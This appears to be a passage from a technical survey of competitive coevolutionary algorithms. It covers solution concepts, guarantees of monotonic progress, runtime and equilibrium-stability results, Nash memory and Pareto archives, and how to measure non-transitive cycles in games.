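If no single strategy is best, it may make more sense to evaluate a set of strategies together. Relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, does this by letting each population choose the best mixture of its members against the other. If *A*ᵢⱼ is the payoff when member *i* of population *P* meets member *j* of population *Q*, and *p* and *q* are the equilibrium mixtures, the score is

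*v*(*P*, *Q*) = Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *q*ⱼ.

When the population {rock} plays {paper, scissors}, its average score over the two matches is zero, because rock loses to paper and beats scissors. But the second population can play paper every time, which gives the first a score of −1.

If the first population adds paper, {rock, paper} scores −1/3 against {paper, scissors}. Its best mixture plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, which loses an average of a third of a point per game against either paper or scissors. If it adds scissors too, its score rises to +1/3. Adding a member can never lower a population's score, since the mixture can leave it out, and adding a second copy of scissors doesn't affect the score. In a transitive game, the measure compares the best member of each population.

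If *Q* contained every possible strategy, the score would be minus the exploitability of *P*'s best mixture. Any real *Q* is only a sample, so a good score can hide a gap that both populations share. For example, {paper} ties with {rock, paper}, but scissors, which neither population contains, would beat paper every time.

Two populations can also tie even when one is better at punishing mistakes. Balduzzi and colleagues describe several populations that each contain a rock, a paper and a scissors, with outcomes close to chance in some populations and nearly certain in others. Any two of these populations score zero against each other, because each can mix its members equally. But against an opponent who always plays rock, paper wins far more often if it comes from a population where outcomes are nearly certain.

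## What counts as a solution, and when is progress guaranteed?

The best player by Elo rating may not be the best by exploitability, because Elo measures average results and exploitability measures the worst case. Playing more matches won't resolve the difference, so someone has to decide what the search is for. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a survey chapter on the field, therefore separates what coevolutionary algorithms are meant to find from how they should find it.

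A solution concept is a rule that determines what counts as a solution. In *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization*, Popovici (2017) starts with a set of candidates *S*, a set of tests *T* and a function *M*(*s*, *t*) that gives the outcome when candidate *s* meets test *t*. Given these, the solution concept returns the solutions, which may be single candidates, sets of candidates or mixtures. In one of her examples, a candidate is a way of placing a few expensive valves in a network of water pipes, a test is a pattern of damage, and the outcome measures how much of the network still gets water. In a game, the tests are the strategies that an opponent could play.

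*T* is usually far too large to try in full. Each evaluation fills in one cell of the payoff table, but a candidate's quality depends on its whole row. The algorithm therefore has to search for informative tests as well as good candidates.

### Five solution concepts, one table

Suppose there are four candidates and three tests, and higher scores are better for the candidate:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
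|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| **B** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **D** | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Five common solution concepts give five different answers:

| Solution concept | What counts as a solution | Solution here |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected score | The candidate with the best average over all tests | A, with an average of 6 |
| Best worst case | The candidate whose lowest score is highest | B, which never scores below 4 |
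| Simultaneous maximisation | A candidate with the top score on every test | None |
| Pareto-optimal set | Every candidate that no other candidate dominates | A, B and C |
| Nash equilibrium | Mixtures of candidates and tests from which neither side gains by deviating | Half A and half C, against test 3 half the time and tests 1 and 2 a quarter each |

One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. For example, B dominates D. In the Nash equilibrium, an opponent chooses the tests to make the candidate score low. An equal mixture of A and C averages 4.5 on every test, which is better than B's guaranteed 4, and the mixture of tests in the table keeps every candidate to 4.5 or less.

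Which candidate has the highest average depends on how many similar tests there are. With two more copies of test 3, C would have the best average, at 5.4. A second scissors player caused the same problem for Elo ratings. The other four concepts would give the same candidates as before.

The five concepts do not conflict if some candidate is perfect on every test. A sorting network that sorts every input has the best average and the best worst case, and it dominates every network that fails on any input. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves tie on their average and on their worst case, and none is best against everything. The Pareto-optimal set contains all three, as the slide *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* shows. Only the Nash equilibrium gives a useful strategy, which is to play each move with equal probability.

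### Tests as separate objectives

Pareto coevolution selects candidates by dominance, treating each test as a separate objective instead of adding up the scores. It would keep C, which scores nothing on two of the three tests, because C is the best at test 3. Like competitive fitness sharing, this protects rare skills, but no one has to decide how many points a rare skill is worth.

It doesn't need every test either. In the table above, tests 2 and 3 are enough to show which candidates dominate which. With only tests 1 and 2, A would wrongly appear to dominate every other candidate. De Jong and Pollack (2003) showed that coevolution can in principle find tests that evaluate candidates as well as the full set would.

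The number of tests can also overstate how many different skills a game requires. De Jong, in *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, gives an example from a small version of Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. The second player has nine distinct strategies to test the first player with, but a first player's position on just two underlying dimensions determines how it does against all nine.

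Pareto dominance often can't separate candidates. A candidate that is the best at a single test stays in the Pareto-optimal set, however badly it does on the rest. With many independent tests, most of the population may be in that set, which leaves selection little basis for choosing among them.

### Does the best solution so far keep improving?

Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, imagines an algorithm that remembers and can use every strategy it has found, and that periodically reports the best solution so far. Ficici asks whether the reported solutions improve monotonically, meaning they never get worse.

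To answer this, he constructs a preference relation that ranks individual strategies and combinations of strategies by how good they are. Each new report should rank at least as high as the one before. This can't happen if the reports go from A to B and back to A and each switch counts as an improvement, because then A would be better than itself.

Ficici shows that the solution concept behind the conventional coevolutionary algorithm, which is to find the highest scorer, doesn't guarantee monotonic improvement. In an example with two candidates and six tests, A passes tests 1, 4, 5 and 6, while B passes tests 2 and 3. Both candidates are available from the start, but the algorithm encounters the tests in order and keeps its previous answer in a tie. It therefore switches from A to B after test 3, although A passes more of the six tests, and returns to A after test 5.

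| Tests found | Passed by A | Passed by B | Highest scorer reported | Nash mixture of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A | A |
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | A | Half A, half B |
| 1–3 | 1 | 2 | B | Half A, half B |
| 1–4 | 2 | 2 | B | Half A, half B |
| 1–5 | 3 | 2 | A | Half A, half B |
| 1–6 | 4 | 2 | A | Half A, half B |

The highest scorer changes from A to B and back to A, so the algorithm returns to a solution it had rejected, even though it has discarded nothing. The answer really does get worse during this cycle. Measured on all six tests, the quality of the reported candidate falls from 4 to 2, then returns to 4.

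The algorithm still makes a weaker kind of progress. The number of known tests that the reported candidate passes never falls (it goes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4), and that candidate is always a best answer given the tests found so far. Once the algorithm has found all the tests, it also has the right answer. But the *share* of known tests passed starts at 100%, falls to 50% and ends at 67%.

The Nash mixture changes only once, when the first test that A fails appears. Tests 3 to 6 repeat distinctions that tests 1 and 2 have already made, so they don't affect the mixture.

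Ficici contrasts the conventional solution concept, which selects the highest scorer, with the game-theoretic one, Nash equilibrium. The argument for Nash equilibrium is easiest to see in a symmetric zero-sum game, where an equilibrium strategy must at least tie with every known strategy. Suppose the algorithm keeps its current mixture of strategies until it finds a strategy that beats it. The algorithm stores that strategy, so the old mixture can't meet the requirement again and the algorithm never returns to it. An algorithm that keeps the highest scorer can return to one it discarded, because a new test can cancel the effect of an old one.

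When candidates and tests are different kinds of things, the guarantee covers the whole equilibrium, not the candidates' side alone. Suppose candidate A scores 3, 1 and 1 on three tests, and candidate B scores 2, 2 and 0. As the tests arrive in order, the candidate with the best worst-case score is A, then B, then A again. Mixing the two doesn't improve the worst case, so the candidates' side of the Nash equilibrium switches in the same way. When A returns, though, it is paired with different tests and guarantees a score of only 1, not 3.

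Even in a symmetric game, monotonic doesn't mean that exploitability falls at every step. Suppose a strategy loses only to one rival, and only narrowly. When the algorithm discovers the rival, it switches to it. If some undiscovered strategy beats the rival in every game, the newly reported strategy is far more exploitable than the old one. The switch was justified given the strategies found so far, and the algorithm will never go back to the old strategy on its own, but someone with the full payoff table would not have switched.

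### What a guarantee of monotonic progress leaves out

An algorithm that reports one strategy and never finds another satisfies Ficici's condition, since its reports never get worse. The guarantee covers only what happens to strategies once the search finds them, so it doesn't ensure that the search will find the ones it needs or limit how long that would take.

The guarantee also assumes unlimited memory. Real algorithms have to discard strategies, and a discarded strategy can no longer be used to rule out the solutions it once beat. Archive algorithms are designed to preserve the guarantee by storing selected candidates and tests. Even with enough memory, comparing each new candidate with everything stored takes more computation as the search goes on.

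### How long does it take to find an equilibrium?

Runtime analysis gives mathematical bounds on how long an algorithm will take to find a solution. A strategy is usually a string of *n* bits, so each player has 2ⁿ strategies. An algorithm counts as efficient if its expected runtime grows polynomially in *n*, for example as *n*² or *n*³, rather than exponentially.

Lehre (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, gave the first proof of this kind for competitive coevolution. His algorithm, PDCoEA, has two populations. To choose parents, it draws two pairs at random, (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂), with one member from each population. It keeps the first pair if

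- *x*₁ does at least as well against *y*₁ as *x*₂ does, and
- *y*₁ does at least as well against *x*₁ as *y*₂ does.

Otherwise it keeps the second pair. It then mutates the chosen pair and repeats this until it has filled two new populations. Lehre proved that the algorithm finds a solution in expected polynomial time on a game called Bilinear, which has a saddle point (a Nash equilibrium in which neither side mixes strategies). He also described settings in which it almost certainly needs exponential time.

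*Concentration Tail-Bound Analysis of Coevolutionary and Bandit Learning Algorithms* (2024) strengthens a similar result for a related algorithm, RLS-PD, on the same game. An expected time is an average, so it can be low even if a few runs are extremely long. The new bound shows that the probability of such runs falls exponentially with their length.

Competition can also make a problem solvable. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) proves that a standard evolutionary algorithm can't efficiently solve Diagonal, a game in which every contest has only two possible outcomes, while a coevolutionary version can. The coevolutionary algorithm holds one string for each side. The sides take turns producing a batch of mutated copies of their own string and selecting among them by their results against the other side's current string.

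*A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (2024) describes an earlier result by Benford and Lehre about a class of symmetric zero-sum games. They proved that no coevolutionary algorithm that keeps only one individual between generations can find optimal strategies for these games efficiently. An algorithm that evolves a probability distribution over strategies finds an optimal strategy in polynomial time with high probability. Whether self-play against only the latest version is efficient therefore depends on the game, even when strategies are simple bit strings.

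### Finding an equilibrium and then losing it

A runtime proof usually measures the time until the algorithm first finds the equilibrium. In practice nobody knows when this has happened, so the algorithm keeps running and may lose the equilibrium. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, study what happens after the equilibrium is first found. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does strictly worse.

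An algorithm is called stable if, once a share *γ* of all possible pairs between the two populations is at the equilibrium, the share almost certainly stays at that level for a time exponential in the population size. The main threat is mutation, which keeps replacing good strategies with altered copies. Let *q* be the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged. If *q* is less than *γ*, no selection method can make the algorithm stable on long bitstrings with a single solution, because mutation would destroy too many copies of the equilibrium pair even if selection picked it every time.

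For PDCoEA on games with a single strict equilibrium, Benford and Lehre prove that stability is certain when *q* exceeds

*q*₀(*γ*) = 1 / (3√*γ* − 2*γ*)².

The threshold is lowest, at 64/81 or about 79%, when three quarters of each population are at the equilibrium, so that *γ* = 9/16. If every bit mutates independently, this allows an average of only about 0.12 changed bits per string. A common default in evolutionary computing, an average of one changed bit per string, is far too high for PDCoEA because it leaves a pair unchanged only about 14% of the time. With any method that chooses between two candidates on each side, the equilibrium almost disappears from the populations within a short time if *q* is below 25%, provided the strings are long and the populations large.

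Lowering the mutation rate helps to keep an equilibrium, but it slows the search for one and doesn't guarantee that a new discovery will spread. At *γ* = 1/4, the threshold reaches 100%, and Benford and Lehre prove that the formula can't be improved for some games. In the worst case, then, no mutation rate above zero is safe for an equilibrium that makes up a quarter of the pairs, let alone for a single new copy.

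Benford and Lehre tested PDCoEA and a tournament-based algorithm on three zero-sum games, with 10,000 individuals in each population. They varied the share of the starting populations that played the known equilibrium and did 25 runs per setting. The boundary between stable and unstable runs always lay between the limits Benford and Lehre had predicted, but its position varied with the game. Each run had a budget of 400,000 payoff evaluations, which is about 13 generations if PDCoEA uses three evaluations per selected pair. The experiments therefore support the predictions about early losses better than those about very long periods.

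Stability and runtime proofs can also be combined to bound regret, the amount that players could have gained by using the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If an algorithm is stable and reaches the equilibrium quickly enough from any starting point, its long-run average regret becomes exponentially small as the populations grow.

None of this covers the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, which isn't strict because every move ties against the equal mixture. A population can represent a mixed equilibrium by containing several strategies in the right proportions, but only if selection keeps those proportions steady. Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, examined this in simple games where the players' combined winnings can vary. A population can settle only at Nash equilibria when selection is proportional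 to fitness. Most of the other common selection methods failed to reach the mixed equilibria, and some produced cycles or chaos, so a population can move away from the solutions even when the solution concept is sound.

### Free lunches

All these results concern particular games or classes of games. They don't settle whether some algorithms are better than others across all games. For ordinary optimisation, the "no free lunch" theorems show that any two search algorithms that never repeat a trial perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

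In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready prove that some self-play algorithms outperform others when averaged over all possible problems. In their set-up, the training games are used to choose a champion, which is then scored by its worst-case payoff, the one it gets against the opponent's most damaging reply.

Their smallest example gives the champion two moves and the opponent two replies to each. Every combination has a payoff of either 1/2 or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff tables. Suppose training has tried one reply to each move, and move 1 earned 1/2 while move 2 earned 1. Move 1's worst case must be 1/2. Move 2's worst case depends on the untried reply. It is 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 3/4. An algorithm that chooses move 2 therefore does better, on average over the remaining tables, than one that chooses move 1.

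The usual theorem fails here because the final score depends on replies that training may not have included. The worst cases are also unevenly distributed, even when all payoff tables are equally likely. Both moves have a worst case of 1/2 in 9 of the 16 tables, but a worst case of 1 in only one table. An algorithm can use this, for example, by no longer testing a move once it has found a reply that makes that move score worse than another move's worst case.

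The order of the tests matters too. Wolpert and Macready compare trying every reply to one move with trying one reply to each of several moves. With ten replies per move, ten trials and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, their analysis gives the following expected worst-case payoffs:

| Training | Expected worst-case payoff |
|---|---|
| No trials | 0.091 |
| One reply to each of ten moves | 0.100 |
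| All ten replies to one move | 0.123 |

Testing one candidate thoroughly is better here because a single good result is weak evidence about the worst of ten replies. However, the averages cover every possible payoff table, and most of those are random noise. In a real game, similar moves tend to have similar results, so a different search could easily do better.

The advantage can persist even when the opponent is imperfect. In Wolpert and Macready's two-move example, the better choice of move kept its lead of 1/4 even when the opponent knew only one of the four payoffs.

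The exception to the no-free-lunch result requires a champion, a strategy selected for a final contest. Models of biological coevolution have no champion; populations just grow and shrink. Wolpert and Macready show that the no-free-lunch result still holds in these models, as long as the process never revisits the same state. *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution* extends this work by classifying coevolutionary algorithms by solution concept, so whether one algorithm can be better than another on average depends on what counts as a solution for both.

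## Does remembering past opponents prevent forgetting?

Remembering past opponents can keep a population from losing a skill that no current opponent tests. Whether it also stops the population from cycling depends on how much weight each stored opponent gets and which ones the algorithm discards when its memory is full.

### The hall of fame

The simplest memory is the hall of fame, which Rosin and Belew introduced in 1997 and tried on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. The algorithm saves the best individual of every generation and tests newcomers against a sample of these champions as well as against current opponents. If tennis players stop using drop shots, a stored champion who used them still wins points against anyone who can't return one. Stored copies also don't mutate, so they can't be changed by the mutations that can destroy an equilibrium in Benford and Lehre's populations.

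A uniform sample treats all champions alike, which is a problem if only one of them has a decisive skill. Suppose the hall holds 1,000 champions, one of whom plays drop shots, and each newcomer meets ten of them at random. Only 1% of newcomers will meet the drop-shot player. Playing all 1,000 matches doesn't solve this, because losing to that one champion lowers the score by only a thousandth. A newcomer that can no longer return drop shots but beats two more of the other champions gets a higher score, although a rival that exploited its weakness would beat it every time. The problem gets worse during a run, since each champion's share of the hall shrinks as the hall grows.

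Nor does playing the whole hall stop cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, let each new champion be the exact best response to all earlier champions, weighted equally, with the old champion staying on if there is a tie:

| Champion | Generations | Exploitability of an equal mixture of the whole hall at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 2–4 | 0.50 |
| Scissors | 5–10 | 0.30 |
| Rock | 11–19 | 0.21 |
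| Paper | 20–31 | 0.16 |

The champions still cycle in the same order, each with an exploitability of 1, but they change more slowly because each one needs more wins to outweigh a longer history. A player who drew a champion at random from the hall for every game, however, would become harder and harder to exploit. Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play. The hall therefore contains a good strategy, but the algorithm fails to use it because it outputs only the latest champion.

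### Nash memory

Ficici and Pollack's Nash memory, from 2003, reports a mixture of the stored strategies and calculates how much weight each should get. Wang (2017), in *Turing Learning with Nash Memory*, describes its two stores. The first, *N*, holds the strategies that have positive weight in the current mixture. The second, *M*, holds strategies that have no weight at present but may need it again. Each update works as follows:

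1. A search method, such as an evolutionary algorithm, proposes new strategies.
2. Each newcomer plays against the current mixture. The algorithm keeps those that win on average and discards the rest.
3. The winners play each other and everything in *N* and *M*, which gives a payoff table for all of them.
4. A linear program finds a Nash equilibrium of this table.
5. The strategies with positive weight become the new *N*, and the others go into *M*. If *M* is over its capacity, the algorithm removes some of them.

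A linear program maximises a quantity subject to constraints that contain no squares or products of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the weights *x*ᵢ, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the guaranteed score *v*. If *A*ᵢⱼ is what strategy *i* wins against strategy *j*, the program makes *v* as large as possible while keeping

Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ ≥ *v* for every stored strategy *j*.

In rock-paper-scissors, the memory needs only three discoveries:

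| Newcomer | Score against current mixture | New mixture | *N* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | Rock | Rock | Empty |
| Paper | +1 | Paper | Paper | Rock |
| Scissors | +1 | One third each | Rock, paper, scissors | Empty |

With weights *r*, *p* and *s*, the constraints in the last row are *v* ≤ *p* − *s*, *v* ≤ *s* − *r* and *v* ≤ *r* − *p*. These are the earlier exploitability formulas with the signs reversed, so the highest possible *v* is zero, which requires equal weights. After that, every newcomer averages zero against the mixture and the memory stops changing. Plain self-play also found the same three strategies, but it kept cycling through them indefinitely.

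If *M* has unlimited capacity, Ficici's argument for Nash equilibrium applies. The mixture always at least ties with every stored strategy, so the algorithm never returns to a mixture that a stored strategy beats. Each update also adds at least one new strategy to the memory, so in a game with a finite number of strategies the updates must eventually stop. As long as the search always finds a winning newcomer when one exists, they stop at a mixture that no strategy can exploit.

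That condition is hard to meet in a large game. The memory also doesn't keep newcomers that lose. If the search finds paper first and then rock, rock loses to paper, so the algorithm discards it. When it later finds scissors, the best mixture of paper and scissors is scissors alone, which loses to rock. The search then has to find rock again.

As the mixture improves, new strategies that beat it also become harder to find, because a strategy may need several changes at once before it wins. To deal with this, the search can evolve strategies against the same mixture for a while before the memory updates. In Ficici and Pollack's own test on the non-transitive numbers game, each of these periods lasted 30 generations, and the ten fittest strategies produced 90 offspring. Wang reports that Nash memory did better there than both a memory of each generation's best individuals and the dominance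 tournament. This is encouraging, but Nash memory was built to handle cycles, and the numbers game is full of them.

### When the memory is full

The guarantee no longer holds once the algorithm has to discard strategies it may need later. If *M* has no room in the rock-paper-scissors example, the algorithm discards rock when paper replaces it. Scissors then beats paper, and the linear program has only those two to choose from, so it picks scissors and the algorithm discards paper. Rock comes back next, and the cycle repeats. A single free place in *M* prevents this, because rock is still in memory when scissors arrives. A larger game may need many more places, and there is usually no way to know how many.

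Wang lists several rules for choosing what to discard. The algorithm can remove the strategies with the lowest total score, those that have been in the mixture least often, or random ones. The first rule has the same flaw as the uniform hall of fame, as one of Wang's examples shows. A man has four ways to spend the evening, and what each is worth to him depends on where his partner goes:

| His choice | She goes to the football | She goes to the opera | Total |
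|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Opera | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Prepare for an exam | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write a thesis | 8 | −1 | 7 |

Opera has the lowest total, so he would forget that option first. Yet both of them going to the opera is an equilibrium, given her payoffs in the example. No equilibrium includes his going to the football, because some other choice is worth more to him however likely she is to pick each option.

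### Games in which the players have different roles

Ficici and Pollack's original Nash memory requires a symmetric game, which rules out predator-prey games and poker in which one player always acts first. One solution is to make the game symmetric by giving each player a strategy for both roles and adding the two results. But then the mixture can't give weight to a good strategy for one role without giving the same weight to the strategy paired with it for the other role.

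Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006), in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*, avoid this by giving each seat its own *N* and *M*. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the current mixtures and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are newcomers for the two seats, the memory updates when

*E*(*t*₁, *s*₂) + *E*(*t*₂, *s*₁) > 0,

where *E* is the average payoff to the strategy named first. The guarantee that progress is monotonic then extends to asymmetric games. An earlier paper, Oliehoek, Vlassis and de Jong's *Coevolutionary Nash in Poker Games* (2005), had already evolved a separate population for each player, and the 2006 experiments used a poker game with eight cards.

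Wang objects that the sum can hide an improvement. If one newcomer gains 1 and the other loses 2, the sum is −1 and neither changes the memory. The objection is right, although his example game doesn't illustrate it, because it starts from a pair of choices that isn't an equilibrium. The problem didn't affect the poker experiments, where the newcomers were best responses and so did at least as well as the mixtures they were meant to replace.

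Wang's own rule, to update if either newcomer scores above zero, works only if the game is equally good for both seats. Suppose that under perfect play the first seat wins 0.1 per game and the second seat loses 0.1. A second-seat newcomer that loses only 0.05 is then an improvement, but Wang's rule doesn't count it as one. Comparing each newcomer's score with what its own seat currently earns would fix both problems.

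Nash memory has also been applied outside ordinary games. Wang added a version of it to Turing Learning, in which one population evolves imitations of a robot's behaviour and another evolves classifiers that try to tell the imitations from the real robot. He reports faster learning, but the thesis is inconsistent about how much faster. Computing time fell by 35.4% according to the abstract, but *to* 35% according to the introduction.

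Oliehoek, Savani and Gallego applied Parallel Nash Memory to generative adversarial networks, where one network produces artificial data and another learns to detect it. They report solutions that were less exploitable than those of the usual training methods and less prone to mode collapse, in which the first network produces only a few kinds of output. The guarantee here covers a "resource-bounded" equilibrium. A neural network can't search every possible response, so there may be a better one that training can't find.

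### Storing candidates and the tests that separate them

Archives can also serve other solution concepts. De Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) aims for the Pareto-optimal set. As Jaśkowski and Krawiec describe it in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, the archive accepts a new candidate only if no stored candidate dominates it, and it accepts a new test if the candidate needs that test to avoid being dominated. For example, a stored candidate that passes tests 1 and 2 dominates a newcomer that fails both. But if the newcomer passes a new test 3 that the stored candidate fails, the archive accepts both the newcomer and test 3.

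IPCA guarantees monotonic progress towards the Pareto-optimal set because it never discards a test. But the store of tests can grow without limit, and IPCA has to evaluate new candidates on all of them.

The Layered Pareto-Coevolution Archive (LAPCA) is designed to limit this growth. It sorts candidates into layers, where the first contains the non-dominated candidates, the second contains those that would be non-dominated without the first layer, and so on. The archive keeps the first *l* layers, plus enough tests to tell apart candidates in the same layer or in neighbouring ones. A small *l* reduces computation but makes the archive less reliable, and the best value usually isn't known in advance.

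MaxSolve (de Jong, 2005) is designed for a different solution concept, the highest expected score. Even an archive that never discards anything can guarantee only weak progress towards the highest expected score, because it can return to a candidate it had rejected, as in Ficici's example with six tests.

Jaśkowski and Krawiec's own method, the Coordinate System Archive (COSA), exploits the fact that many tests measure the same skill at different levels of difficulty. It arranges the known tests on axes, each running from easy to hard. It then tries to keep one test from each axis, choosing a set that a single non-dominated candidate can pass. It checks the candidates whose weakest skill is strongest first, to discourage over-specialisation. It also keeps all the non-dominated candidates, plus a few extra tests and candidates so that the relations between the stored tests and candidates don't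 change later.

They compared the three Pareto archives on a numbers game in which each test picks out its own highest number, and a candidate passes if its number in the same position is at least as high. Tests can easily end up all picking the same position, and then the other numbers stop mattering. There were 20 candidates and 20 tests, and mutation changed two numbers at a time, each by a random amount between −0.2 and +0.1, so it usually did harm. Each run ended after a million contests. Bigger archives used up more contests per generation, which left fewer generations for the search:

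| Numbers per player | COSA | IPCA | LAPCA, 3 layers | LAPCA, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 981 | 408 | 915 | 488 |
| 3 | 928 | 344 | 381 | 51 |
| 5 | 706 | 345 | 105 | 41 |

These numbers of generations are averages over ten runs. With five numbers per player, LAPCA with ten layers used about 24,000 contests per generation and COSA about 1,400. COSA was also the best at raising each player's lowest number, which measures over-specialisation here. With five numbers, neither IPCA nor LAPCA raised it much, even though IPCA's guarantee still held. So an archive can prevent the search from regressing but use so much of the computation that the search makes little progress.

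The size of COSA's advantage may not carry over to other games. The tests in this game fall neatly onto a few axes, which suits COSA because it looks for axes. Jaśkowski and Krawiec leave open whether real problems are similar. They were surprised that IPCA beat LAPCA with three numbers, since earlier work had found the opposite. They suspect that LAPCA's archive grew too large because their set-up didn't recombine parents, but they didn't test this.

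### One past opponent as a yardstick

In a more recent method, each population uses a single slowly changing opponent as a fixed point of comparison. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, call this opponent a marker gene. Every individual plays the marker and a random sample of current opponents, and its fitness is

*F* = *αB* + (1 − *α*)*G*,

where *B* is its score against the marker and *G* its average against the sample. The weight *α* is 0.9 until the individual's score against the marker reaches a target. After that, if the individual is still below the target against current opponents, *α* falls towards 0.5. An individual that has learned to beat only the marker therefore gains less from it.

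The marker changes only when the top quarter of the population has stayed above the target for several generations in a row. The new marker is the opponent that has survived longest, with fitness as the tie-breaker. Both conditions keep brief changes in the opposing population from affecting the marker.

Shi and colleagues tested this on rock-paper-scissors with two populations of 100, in which each individual was a set of three probabilities. The populations kept cycling both without memory and with a hall of fame. A version that used Pareto dominance lost its diversity and stagnated. With the marker, the average strategy settled close to one third for each move. Halving the populations to 50 made the results worse and more variable. The experimenters used their knowledge of the solution to set the target at −0.005, just below the equilibrium payoff of zero.

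A later version in the same paper adjusts the target automatically. It also draws each new marker at random from a limited archive of past individuals that did well against their contemporaries. Shi and colleagues compared it with several other methods on larger versions of rock-paper-scissors. Two of these were policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a population method from deep reinforcement learning, and optimistic gradient descent (OGDA), which adjusts strategies by following gradients. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final strategy and the equilibrium, which is zero if they are identical:

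| Number of moves | Marker method | PSRO | OGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00051 | 0.00071 | 0.0000054 |
| 100 | 0.0043 | 0.0117 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0108 | 0.0011 | 0.0112 |

With 100 moves, the marker method was the best of the methods tested. With 1,000 moves, it reduced the divergence by only about 4% from its starting value, and PSRO ended up ten times closer to the equilibrium. These figures contradict the paper's claim that only the marker method combines high precision with strong convergence in every game. The theory is also narrower than Nash memory's guarantee, because it covers only symmetric games in which the players' interests are completely opposed, and it mainly explains why populations near an equilibrium tend to stay there.

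The method needs little extra computation, because the marker adds just one match per individual in each generation, however long the run. But a single marker probably worked in rock-paper-scissors partly because each individual could play a mixed strategy, so the marker could be close to the equilibrium. If individuals could only play pure strategies, any marker would be rock, paper or scissors, and the population could beat it with a move that is just as exploitable.

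## How common are non-transitive cycles in real games?

The number of past strategies a learner must remember depends on the game. It must remember three in rock-paper-scissors, but only the latest in the simplest number game. Chess, Go and StarCraft presumably fall in between, because practice makes players better but styles can also counter one another. Determining where a game falls requires a way to separate these two effects.

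### Splitting a payoff table

Suppose A beats B by 0.8, B beats C by 0.8, and A loses to C by 0.2. Give each player a rating equal to the average of its row in the payoff table, counting zero for a match against itself. A's rating is 0.2, B's is 0 and C's is −0.2. Now subtract what the ratings predict from each result:

| Match | Payoff | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
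| B against C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A against C | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.6. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game splits this way into a transitive game, where each payoff is the difference between the two players' ratings, and a cyclic game, where every player's wins and losses average out to zero.

A game can have a cyclic remainder without containing a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, for example with probability 55%, while player 2 beats player 3 far more often, for example with probability 95%. The obvious ranking is 1, 2, 3. But if the payoff is the probability of winning minus one half, the row averages are 0.03, 0.13 and −0.17, which puts player 2 first and leaves a cyclic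 remainder of 0.15. Elo also wrongly ranks player 2 first, because player 2 wins more games overall. The game isn't transitive in Balduzzi and colleagues' stricter sense, even though it has no cycle.

The size of the cyclic part also depends on the scale. In a game that follows Elo's formula exactly, if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then A beats C 98.8% of the time. The cyclic part is zero when measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), but 0.10 when measured as probability minus one half, because probabilities can't go above 100%. So calling a game "20% cyclic" means little without stating the scale and which players are in the table.

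### The disc game

The standard example of a purely cyclic game with infinitely many strategies is the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues use to show self-play failing. Each agent is a point in a disc, and the payoff to the agent at (*v*₁, *v*₂) against the agent at (*w*₁, *w*₂) is

*v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁.

This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre, multiplied by the sine of the angle from the first point to the second. An agent therefore beats everyone in the half-turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone in the other half. The best response to an opponent is on the rim, a quarter-turn clockwise from the opponent. If self-play starts on the rim and finds the exact best response each time, it returns to its starting point after four steps. Three agents evenly spaced around the centre form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and the results become more decisive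 as the agents move outward. Only the agent at the centre is unexploitable, and it draws every match.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that a finite group of players in the disc game contains a cycle only if the centre of the disc lies inside the region that the players' points enclose. When it does, a single cycle runs through all the players. Otherwise, the players have a strict ranking. Someone who saw only agents from one half of the disc would therefore conclude that the game was perfectly transitive.

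They also showed that every payoff table, once converted to log-odds, is a sum of disc games of which at most one is transitive. If the largest of these is the transitive one, they call the whole game transitive. (*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proposes a variant that has one transitive disc and makes sure that all the others are cyclic.)

### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) hypothesizes that the games people enjoy have little non-transitivity among their weakest and strongest strategies and a great deal among those in between. If a game's strategies are stacked by strength, with the width at each height showing the amount of non-transitivity among strategies of that strength, the stack is shaped like a spinning top.

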